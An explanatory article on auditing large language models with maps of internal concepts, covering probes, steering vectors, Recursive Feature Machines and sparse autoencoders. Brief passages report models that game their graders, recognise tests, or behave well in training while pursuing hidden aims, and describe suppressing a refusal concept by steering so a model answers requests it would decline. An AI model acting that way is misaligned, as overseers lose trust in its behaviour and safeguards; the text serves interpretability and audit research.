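# Auditing large language models with maps of their internal concepts

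## What a concept map is and what an audit asks of it

A concept map of a large language model lists the concepts that researchers have found in the model's internal activity and includes a way to tell which of them are active while the model processes a given text. Some maps also record how the concepts relate to one another. Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, a set of course notes on the internals of language models, sketches a similar "atlas of neural concepts". Researchers propose such maps as an aid to auditing, which means investigating a model, usually before release, to report findings about it.

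Auditors need a map of a model's concepts because nobody writes those concepts in by hand. Developers design the training procedure, which produces billions of unlabelled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what those numbers do.

### Tokens, layers, activations and neurons

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) states that models usually have anywhere from 30 or fewer layers to 80 or more, and that each list usually contains several thousand numbers.

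Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, never from later ones. The feed-forward part then works on each token's list separately, using thousands of hidden units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, passes the sum through a function that mutes most negative values, and adds a fixed pattern of numbers back to the list in proportion to the result. Both parts add to the list without overwriting it, so it serves as a shared memory for all the layers. Researchers call this list the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token of the answer comes from those scores.

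An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A 200-token prompt in a 40-layer model produces 8,000 activations. If each contains 4,000 numbers, that is 32 million numbers for a page of text.

A concept can spread over many neurons, and one neuron can respond to several concepts, so researchers turned from single neurons to other units. They may have been too quick to do so, and neurons remain candidates for a map. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the learned units meant to replace them. A description is sparse if a few units at a time account for most of the computation.

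### Concepts as directions

Most concept maps rest on the linear representation hypothesis. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and the hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. The further an activation lies along the direction for a concept, the more strongly the concept is present. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a formal version, in which every activation h at a given layer is a weighted sum:

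h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is an offset shared by all texts, each v is a concept direction of length one, and each α is the amount of that concept in the activation. The directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. To estimate how much of a concept an activation contains, one projects the activation onto the concept's direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

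Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, the offset were zero, and the concept vector for medicine were (0.6, 0, 0.8). A sentence about a nurse changing a dressing produces the activation (2, 1, 3), so its score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. A sentence about a train leaving at noon produces (1, 4, −0.5) and scores 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. The train sentence scores lower, even though its activation is longer, because very little of that length lies in the medical direction.

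The example also shows how a reading can go wrong. Suppose the concept vector for accounting is (0, 0.8, 0.6), which is not at right angles to the one for medicine. A sentence purely about accounting, with activation (0, 4, 3), then scores 2.4 for medicine and would set off a false alarm if the threshold were 2. Real models have far more dimensions, so overlaps between directions can be much smaller, but they also have far more concepts to fit in.

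The same vector can also be used to change the model's activations, which researchers call steering. Adding twice the medical vector to the train sentence's activation raises its medical score from 0.2 to 2.2, and if the hypothesis is right, the model's continuation should shift towards medicine.

The meaning of a score's size depends on the concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness, where a larger score can mean more fur. For an entity such as a particular person, a larger score is better read as stronger evidence that the text refers to that person, or as a sign that the person is more prominent in it.

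*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's prominence partly to a 2013 finding that, in the word vectors of an early language model, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". How well such regularities held depended on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one. In current models, researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places, among other things.

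Researchers have also found concepts that are not single directions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available models, arrange the days of the week in a repeating circle, which takes two directions to describe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim, that every concept is a direction, is "almost certainly false". The weaker claim, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, since anyone can dismiss a counterexample as not one of the "some". They want researchers to state the claim for one concept at a time and to name the model, layer and set of texts. The layer matters because the clearest directions are often found around the middle layers. One broad study of a 28-layer model got its best results at layer 15.

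### The two parts of a map

A concept map needs an inventory and a reading procedure. The inventory is a list of named entries, each of which may be a concept vector, a neuron, or an item from a learned dictionary. The reading procedure runs the model on a text and returns a score for each entry at each token. In the three-number example, the inventory holds two entries, medicine and accounting, and the reading procedure is projection.

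An inventory of concepts is only a glossary without a reliable reading procedure. Gaps in the inventory are harder to notice, because the procedure still returns sensible scores for the concepts that are listed and simply returns nothing for the rest. Coverage, the share of the concepts a model uses that the map includes, is therefore central to an audit, but nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts to measure it against.

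One way to build the inventory is to choose concepts in advance and use an algorithm such as the Recursive Feature Machine to find a vector for each from labelled examples. The other is to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to learn a large dictionary of recurring patterns from unlabelled activations, and then name the patterns. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the mathematician Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, who works on the first method, compares the second to fishing with a big net for one species of fish, and prefers to go in "with bait for the right species". The comparison fits a search for a known concept, but an auditor does not always know which concepts to look for.

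### Three questions for an audit

An auditor may want to find out what a model knows. Here, "knows" means that the model contains information that could shape some of its answers, whether or not it gives that information when asked. Bau Lab points to work by Rager and colleagues on the Chinese DeepSeek models, which refuse to discuss certain political topics although their internal representations encode the relevant concepts. A map used for this purpose must cover many subjects, in enough detail to distinguish knowing of a subject from knowing particular facts about it.

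An auditor may also want to know what a model aims at, or takes to be true, without saying so. Researchers call content unverbalised when the model represents it internally but leaves it out of both its answer and its written reasoning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied a model trained to appease the biases of the systems that graded it, and their readout of its activations included the words "reward" and "bias". In other tests, the readout included "fake" and "fictional" while a model was being evaluated, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Gaps in the inventory of concepts harm this kind of audit most, because the auditor may not know in advance which concept to look for.

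Finally, auditors want to know what is happening in a live conversation, such as whether the model is making up a fact or responding to a request for help with a crime. Monitoring needs only a few well-chosen entries from the map, but the readings must be fast and remain accurate on texts unlike those used to build it.

An auditor could try to learn much of this by asking the model and watching what it does. Outputs are indispensable evidence, because harm comes through what a model says and does. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that methods that work only on behaviour, such as training on human feedback and deliberately trying to provoke bad answers, are not robust against a model that behaves well in training while pursuing something else. A model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe. A model may also be unable to report what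 is going on inside it. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small part of a model's internal activity is in a form it can put into words.

A model's activations can be a better source than its answers, even when nothing suggests concealment. Hazenoot and colleagues took sentences from company reports and news articles that experts had labelled by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. They asked four open models a yes-or-no question about each sentence, and separately trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to make the same judgement. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. They infer that the activations contain information that the model does not show in its response. That is probably right, but the comparison favours the probe, which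 learned from 1,000 labelled sentences while the model had only a definition in its prompt. Some of the probe's lead may come from learning the experts' labelling habits.

All of this requires access to the model's internals. Most users of commercial models can only send prompts and receive answers, so they have no activations to read. Researchers used Recursive Feature Machines to locate 512 concepts in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, but UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* notes that they could not test closed models such as Claude. The developer of a closed model has to do the audit or give an outsider access.

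### Four claims about one fact

Audit findings often slide between four claims that need different evidence. Take a charity with 340 employees, and a model whose training data included the charity's annual report. One might claim that:

- a probe can decode the number of staff from the model's activations;
- the model represents the number of staff;
- the model uses it;
- the model lacks it.

Decoding is the easiest to establish. The auditor gives the model the names of 1,000 organisations, records one activation for each, and trains a probe on 800 of them to separate organisations with more than 250 staff from smaller ones. Suppose it sorts 180 of the remaining 200 correctly. If the 200 divide about evenly between large and small, the activations clearly contain information from which a simple formula can recover size. (If 180 of them are small, a probe that always answered "small" would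 have done as well.)

The probe may be using information about fame rather than staff, though, because large organisations are also more famous. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a similar case from grammar, where a probe for grammatical category may succeed only because the activations identify the word. A probe can even memorise which word goes with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task with random labels. A probe that also does well on this task is memorising.

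The model represents the number of staff if something inside it stands for that number and not for a correlate such as fame. Organisations whose size and fame don't match, such as an obscure cleaning contractor with 30,000 workers, help to tell the two apart. A representation can also be wrong. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, distinguishes information that is merely present from information in a usable format, and holds that only the latter can misrepresent. If the charity has grown to 900 people since the annual report, the model may still represent it as having 340. An auditor who wants to know what the model represents as true should look for 340, so a probe trained on the correct figures has a slightly different target.

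Some philosophers hold that a system represents information only if it also uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses one such proposal, by Harding, which ties use to a particular task. For an audit, it is more practical to treat the claim that a model contains information separately from the claim that it uses it, because different experiments test them. To test use, the auditor changes the model's internal value for the charity's staff count from 340 to 200 and asks the model whether a rule for employers with more than 250 staff applies to the charity. If the answer changes from yes to no, and a change of the same size in a random direction does not affect it, the model uses the number for that question. It may still not use the number when it drafts the charity's fundraising letter.

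Information that can be decoded from a model sometimes has little effect on its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions for the relation between an item and the category above it. In two Llama models, the directions both revealed the category and influenced the model's choice of words. In Qwen3 14B, they often revealed the category reasonably well but barely affected the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthful and deceptive answers and found that many of the features the probe relied on most had little effect on whether the model answered "true" or "false".

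The hardest claim to support is that the model lacks the number. The DeepSeek case shows that a reply of "I don't know" is not enough, and a failed probe is not enough either. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The model did represent the board, but the first probes used the wrong categories. Facts about companies are closer to the charity example. Lee and colleagues cite work in which models had learned both the capitals of countries and the chief executives of companies well, yet a linear formula captured only the capitals. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some internal states, even though swapping those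 states changed the model's answer.

The most reassuring audit findings are claims that something is absent, such as that a model has no hidden goal or never learned how to make a certain weapon. An auditor who searches for such a thing and doesn't find it can report where they looked, what method they used, and how often that method finds similar things in models known to have them.

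## Extracting chosen concepts one at a time

An auditor who already has a concept in mind can search for it directly. They run the model on texts with and without the concept, and look for a direction that separates the two sets of activations. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) finds such directions with the Recursive Feature Machine. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin published a revised version in *Science* in February 2026, which includes a trial on 512 concepts.

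### From prompts to vectors

One of the 512 concepts is a fear of marriage. To extract it, the researchers took general statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and turned each into a prompt asking for the model's thoughts. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The researchers labeled these prompts 1 and the rest 0. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reused this training data in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* and reported that it had 400 statements. For the concept "conspiracy theorist", MIT News describes a smaller set of 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things.

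The model then reads every prompt. At each layer, the researchers keep one activation per prompt, from the last token or one close to it, because a token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it. A model with 32 layers gives 32 sets of 400 activations. For each layer, the researchers fit a predictor that estimates a prompt's label from its activation. They then extract a concept vector from the predictor. This vector has length one and points in the direction that most affects the predictor's estimates.

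To detect the concept in a new text, they project the text's activation at each layer onto that layer's vector. A final small predictor combines the 32 resulting numbers into one score. On texts containing hallucinations or toxic language, this usually worked better than the best single layer. To steer, they skip the final predictor and add the vectors to the activations:

h′ = h + εc

Here h is an activation, c is the concept vector for that layer, and ε is the steering strength. The method steers activations at every token and nearly every layer. It needs little compute because it doesn't change the model's parameters. UC San Diego reports that extracting and steering a concept took under a minute on a single A100 graphics processor.

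The labels can also be numbers on a scale. Beaglehole and colleagues gave two models Amazon reviews of household appliances and used the customers' ratings, from 1 to 5, as labels. They could then vary the strength of the resulting vector to make the models write moderately positive or negative reviews as well as extreme ones.

### Subtracting one mean from another

The simplest way to get a vector from labelled activations is the difference of means, which is the average of the activations that have the concept minus the average of those that don't.

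Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two prompts with the concept give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two prompts without it give (1, 0) and (1, 4), which average (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length one. The second number varies from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both sets, so its difference is zero.

Comparing averages can also miss a concept. Suppose the activations with the concept are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and those without it are (0, 0) and (0, 2). Both sets average (0, 1), so the difference is zero and there is no vector to extract, even though the first number is nonzero only when the concept is present. A concept like "holds a strong opinion" might follow this pattern, with strong support at one end and strong opposition at the other. Linear and logistic regression, two standard methods that predict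 from a single weighted sum, would also fail here.

### How a Recursive Feature Machine finds a direction

A Recursive Feature Machine fits a predictor that can bend, then measures which directions its predictions are most sensitive to. It starts from a formula for how similar two activations x and z are, called a kernel:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / s)

The number s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. M is a square matrix with one row and one column for each number in an activation. It starts as the identity matrix, so the square root is initially the ordinary distance between x and z. Similarity is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they get farther apart.

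The predictor estimates the label of a new activation from its similarity to each of the n training activations:

f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + α₂K(z, x₂) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ)

Kernel ridge regression supplies the weights:

α = (K + μI)⁻¹y

Here y is the list of labels, K is the table of similarities among the training activations, I is the identity matrix, and μ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing very large to match every label exactly. With 400 prompts, this means solving 400 equations in 400 unknowns, however long the activations are.

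Next comes the gradient of f at each training activation, written ∇f(xᵢ). The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation, and each slope gives how fast the prediction rises as that number increases. Multiplying a gradient by itself as an outer product gives a square table whose entry in row i and column j is slope i times slope j. The average of these tables is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

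M = (1/n) [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ]

This matrix becomes the new M in the kernel, and both steps repeat for a set number of rounds. In each new round, distance counts most along the directions that affected the previous round's predictions. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction along which the squared slope of f is largest on average.

The four activations on which the difference of means failed show why the outer product helps. Suppose the fitted predictor is f(x) = x₁²/4, where x₁ is the activation's first number. This predictor labels all four correctly. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the first activation, (−1, 0) at the second, and (0, 0) at the other two, so the gradients average to zero. But the outer products for the first two activations both have a 1 in the top left corner, because −1 times −1 is 1, so they don't cancel. M has 0.5 in the top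 left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its top eigenvector is (1, 0). In the next round, the distance between the two activations without the concept falls from 2 to zero.

The vector is less useful for steering in this example. A curved predictor can detect a concept that lies at both ends of a line, but steering pushes activations only one way along it. Adding (1, 0) moves the first activation further into the concept and the second one out of it. An eigenvector also has no natural sign. Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the sign that makes projections correlate positively with the labels, but here the correlation is zero, so this rule can't determine the sign.

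How much the algorithm matters depends on the task. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, the Recursive Feature Machine did best and the regressions beat the difference of means. When they steered towards Mandarin, German or Spanish, all the methods did about equally well. They also tried to switch a model between Isaac Newton and the American football player Cam Newton. With the Recursive Feature Machine's Isaac vector, the model described Cam Newton as an English mathematician who wrote the *Principia*. With a Cam vector from linear regression, it said Newton invented baseball.

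### The trial on 512 concepts

The 512 concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, fields of expertise, personas and places a person might love. MIT News lists examples such as a fear of buttons, detached amusement, a medievalist, Ada Lovelace and Kuala Lumpur.

To score a concept, the researchers asked the steered model five questions, using the same five for every concept in a class. One question for fears was "What is the scariest thing in the world?" The model answered each question at several steering strengths, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept. The concept's score was the share of the five questions for which at least one answer showed it.

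This scoring is generous because a question counts as a success if any strength passes. On the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers tried six strengths. If each had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, 47% of questions would succeed with a useless vector. Answers at neighbouring strengths resemble one another, so the true inflation is probably much smaller, and scoring random vectors the same way would measure it. The 49.3% that Davarmanesh and colleagues report for the original method on this model is an average over questions, although they describe it as the share of concepts that were steerable. A concept that succeeded on three of five questions counts as 60%.

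Steering can also succeed in a shallow way. In the follow-up study, a model steered towards Albert Einstein addressed a child as "mein young friend", and when steered towards a love of Copenhagen, it said it wanted to learn Danish. Such answers show that the vector captures something associated with the concept, but they give little evidence of what the model knows about Einstein or Copenhagen.

UC San Diego reports that the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. If a vector extracted from English prompts also works in other languages, an auditor can use one map entry for all of them instead of needing a translated set of prompts for each.

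Vectors can also be combined. To get dishonest answers in verse, Beaglehole and colleagues added 1.2 times the poetry vector to the dishonesty vector at each layer and steered with the sum. Earlier researchers had reported failures with such sums. Beaglehole and colleagues support their result only with sample answers and give no success rate.

Steering also exposed weaknesses in safety training. When the researchers weakened the concept of refusal inside a model, it answered requests it would normally decline. Auditors can use this to see how a model would respond if its refusals failed, but anyone who can download an open model can suppress its refusals in the same way.

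Steering may not be the best way to change what a model says. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares ways of controlling language models, found that prompting worked better than the steering methods it tested. Difference of means did well there at detecting concepts, which is mostly what an auditor needs. Auditors use steering to check whether the vector affects the model at all, but even that check can mislead. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) found that a random direction could steer the model on several tasks if the strength varied with the text.

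### Which token and which layer

Many of the failures in the trial came from reading the wrong token. Every prompt to the Llama model ends with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's answer: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* paper used the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the prompts the same and varied the token and the algorithm. One of the algorithms, principal component analysis, pairs activations with and without the concept and takes the direction along which the differences are largest. The scores are averages over all five classes:

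| Algorithm | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machine | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% |
| Difference of means | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 49.1% | 24.2% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 26.8% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 34.2% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 34.6% | 50.8% |

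The choice of token mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Difference of means with a well-chosen token scored 74.4%, far above the Recursive Feature Machine with the original token. The best token also varied by class. For fears, the Recursive Feature Machine scored 10.3% with the closing marker and 74.5% with the opening marker. For moods, it scored 99.0% with the closing marker and 72.5% with the opening marker. An auditor who tried only the closing marker might have wrongly reported that the model barely represents fears.

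Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers allows 4³² combinations, which is too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead used a shortcut, which produced the results in the last column of the table. In the attention part of each layer, the model computes how heavily each token draws on each earlier one. At every layer, they chose the token that drew most heavily on the opening instruction, such as an instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage. They reasoned that a token that draws more heavily on the instruction should contain more of the concept.

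Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same quantity to improve the labels. An instruction to act afraid of snakes greatly changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly changes the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet the original method labels both prompts 1. They replaced the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the instruction. This raised the Recursive Feature Machine's score on the 8-billion-parameter model from 78.2% to 94.8%, and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%. The new labels came with a wider range of strengths, but giving the old labels the same range hardly changed their scores. On Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, however, the graded labels lowered the score from 83.0% to 72.5%, and it took three times as many prompts to raise it to 84.3%.

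The best layers to steer also vary between models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention to the instruction was strongest between layers 5 and 20. It was concentrated in the earlier layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and in the later layers of the larger Qwen models. Steering every layer still worked best on the 8-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, but steering half of them worked nearly as well.

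The choice of layer matters more when researchers steer only one. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used difference of means to extract vectors for 24 concepts, including cities, animals and abstractions. A concept passed if its vector made words for it more likely relative to words for a rival concept, the rival's vector did the opposite, and random vectors did neither. Steering two-thirds of the way through the model at a fixed strength gave pass rates between 25% and 88% on five Qwen3 models, with no clear pattern across the models. When the researchers chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested on the others, the pass rates rose to between 71% and 100%. The best layer was about 80% of the way through every model.

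That is later than the middle layers other studies favour. Wu and colleagues measured the probabilities of particular words, which may explain part of the difference, because late layers are closest to the output. It is safer for an auditor to choose the layer using similar concepts that the model is known to have before searching for the concept in question.

### Strength and model size

Steering strengths are hard to compare between models. Davarmanesh and colleagues used strengths of 0.55 to 0.8 for the smaller Llama model and 15 to 21 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, although all the vectors had length one. Wu and colleagues express the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. The effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then fell, because strong steering damages the model's output generally.

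A single strength may also work for some texts but not others. Hsu and colleagues kept the concept vector fixed and learned a second vector for each layer. The product of this second vector and the current activation sets the strength at each token. Averaged over 11 tasks, this method beat a fixed strength on all four models they tested, whether the concept vectors came from a Recursive Feature Machine, logistic regression or difference of means.

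According to the *Science* paper, "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". If that holds generally, auditors could find targeted extraction easier as models grow. The follow-up results are less clear. With the original yes-or-no labels and the better choice of token, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.2%, while two 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 74.7% and 83.0%. With the graded labels and 400 prompts, the smaller model beat both.

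Wu and colleagues show how a trend with model size can appear by accident. They added the raw difference of means to each Qwen3 model with the same multiplier, and the effect grew steadily from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to size, so the comparison between models was uneven. When they scaled the strengths to the activations and chose layers using separate concepts, they found no significant trend, though their data don't rule out a moderate increase. They also did not test the *Science* paper's method, which steers many layers at once. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found some growth in the Pythia family of models, from 5 steerable concepts out of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, but almost none of it came after 2.8 billion. These results give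 an auditor little reason to expect that a larger model will be easier to read.

### Prompts that differ in more than the concept

A predictor will use any difference between the two sets of prompts. In the fear-of-marriage set, the prompts labelled 1 are longer than the others, contain the word "marriage" and tell the model to play a part. The vector may therefore partly represent role-playing or marriage as well as fear. Adding "Personify someone who is delighted by marriage" to the other prompts would remove most of these differences. The Newton prompts are better matched because both sets open with the same question, "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" But one set is about physics and the other about football, so the vector could partly represent sport.

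To avoid this problem, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built sets of examples for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, they had GPT-4o write two new passages with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In one template for ambition, Miss Anstice says firmly that she wants the girls to understand something. In the passage with ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and in the passage without it, a woman posts that she needs her followers to see something. The setting changed every five examples, from workplaces to sport to politics, so that the concept wasn't tied to any one topic.

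Because GPT-4o doesn't always write what it is told to, the researchers had it label every passage again, using a definition of the concept. They refined the instructions until its labels matched human labels at least 90% of the time on 360 or more passages. They kept only the pairs whose two passages received opposite labels, because keeping single passages might have let a probe learn which sentence structures tend to go with ambition.

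Even with these precautions, a probe could do fairly well by looking for words that are common in sentences about ambition, such as "aim". The researchers compressed the activations until the probe had fewer than 80 parameters, and it remained accurate. This makes it unlikely that the probe memorised examples, but it could still rely on common words. To test for that, an auditor would want passages that show ambition without its usual vocabulary, and passages that use the vocabulary about something else.

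This care takes more work. The four sets contain between 8,296 and 15,350 passages each, compared with 400 prompts per concept in the *Science* trial. But the same set can be used to train probes on any model, so the work needs doing only once per concept.

Steering can reveal that a vector contains more than the chosen concept. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular steering methods on two models and measured how steering towards one behaviour affected others. Some combinations of method, model and behaviour had severe side effects. The side effects alone don't show whether the vector captured more than the intended concept or the model itself represents the behaviours together.

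### Concepts nobody listed

A targeted search always produces a vector, whether or not the model has the concept. An activation in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 numbers. In a space that large, a flat boundary can almost always separate 400 points into two groups, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit on the training prompts is no evidence of a concept. Testing on new prompts is better but still not sufficient, because an instruction to personify someone afraid of made-up "flumbixes" would also leave a detectable trace in the activations, just because the instruction is odd. Wu and colleagues guard against such false positives by comparing each result with results from shuffled labels or pseudo-concepts.

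A targeted search can also miss a concept because nobody thought to list it. The 512 concepts mostly describe how a character might talk. They would not help an auditor looking for a model's secret loyalty to its developer or its knowledge of a particular poison. Longer lists are practical, since at a minute per concept one graphics processor could extract 10,000 vectors in a week. Some methods need even less data, though someone still has to choose the examples. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a forum post about a paper on the subject, reports that a steering vector fitted to one example can control behaviours such as refusal across many inputs.

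Abdelwahab and colleagues see being able to choose the concepts as an advantage. They argue that sparse autoencoders give researchers no control over which concepts they can detect, and that this is a serious problem where trust matters.

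## Learning an inventory without a list of concepts

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts without a list or labels, but they give up control over which concepts they find. They run the model on a large amount of ordinary text, record its activations, and train the autoencoder, a second network, to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and work out afterwards what each one stands for.

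*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty answer and found a strongly active feature for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the Chinese disappeared. The team didn't have to prepare examples of language mixing beforehand. This was easier than looking for something that doesn't appear in the model's output, though, because the fault was visible in the answer.

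### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A model's neurons are a ready-made set of units, and using them requires no second network. Researchers turned away from them mainly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known case, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, according to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

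The leading explanation has been superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in networks small enough to understand completely. On this account, a model has more concepts to represent than numbers to represent them with, so each concept gets a direction and the directions overlap. This works because most concepts are absent from most texts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

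Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers and represent three concepts as directions: chess at (1, 0), volcanoes at (−0.6, 0.8) and tax at (−0.6, −0.8). A text about chess alone, at strength 3, produces the activation (3, 0). Projecting this onto each direction gives scores of 3 for chess and −1.8 for each of the others, which is correct if negative scores count as absent. A text about chess and volcanoes, both at strength 2, produces (0.8, 1.6) and scores 0.8 for each, so the right concepts are detected but at less than half their strength. With all three concepts at strength 2, the activation is (−0.4, 0), so chess appears to be absent and the other two score only 0.24.

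All three concepts change the first number, while volcanoes raise the second and tax lowers it, so neither number stands for a single concept. If real models work like this, a list of neurons would be a poor inventory, and researchers would need a method that recovers the concepts' directions from the activations alone.

### How the dictionary is learned

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* was one of the first papers to try this on language models. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f with one strength for each feature, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

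f = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are tables of weights, and a and b are fixed offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so D is the dictionary. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts all the weights to keep this total low:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with nonzero strength)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, where σ sets any strength below a threshold to zero, and the threshold is learned separately for each feature. Early sparse autoencoders penalised the sum of the strengths instead of the number of nonzero strengths. The Qwen team uses no sparsity penalty, and their encoder keeps only the 50 or 100 largest strengths.

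The medicine and accounting vectors from earlier, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), can serve as two features in a larger dictionary. A sentence about a hospital's accountants querying the price of a scanner produces the activation (1.8, 1.7, 3.6). Suppose the encoder gives medicine a strength of 3, accounting a strength of 2 and everything else zero. The decoder then computes

3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 1.6, 3.6)

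and the only error is 0.1 in the second number. Plain projection would have given 3.96 and 3.52, because the two directions overlap. The encoder has its own weights, separate from the dictionary's, and can learn to allow for the overlap.

With λ at 0.05, the total is 0.01 for the error plus 0.10 for two active features, or 0.11. A third feature could remove the remaining error, but the total would rise to 0.15, so two features are better. If λ were above about 3.4, the description with the lowest total would drop accounting and keep only medicine. A high λ gives short descriptions that are easy to read but omit a text's weaker concepts.

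This formula does not refer to concepts. Training favours any dictionary that rebuilds activations with a low loss, and researchers hope that such a dictionary will match the model's concepts, but it may not. If medicine and accounting nearly always appeared together in the training text, one merged feature would give a lower loss than two separate ones. McDougall and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders have produced such false combinations in small artificial models, and they list whether this also happens in real models as an open problem.

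### Dictionary size, layer and text

A small dictionary has room only for broad or common concepts. In a larger one, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, so a feature for medicine might be replaced by features for nursing, dosages and surgery. Larger dictionaries also include some features that smaller ones miss. McDougall and colleagues found that using larger dictionaries and allowing more features to be active at once improved the reconstruction without making individual features much harder to interpret.

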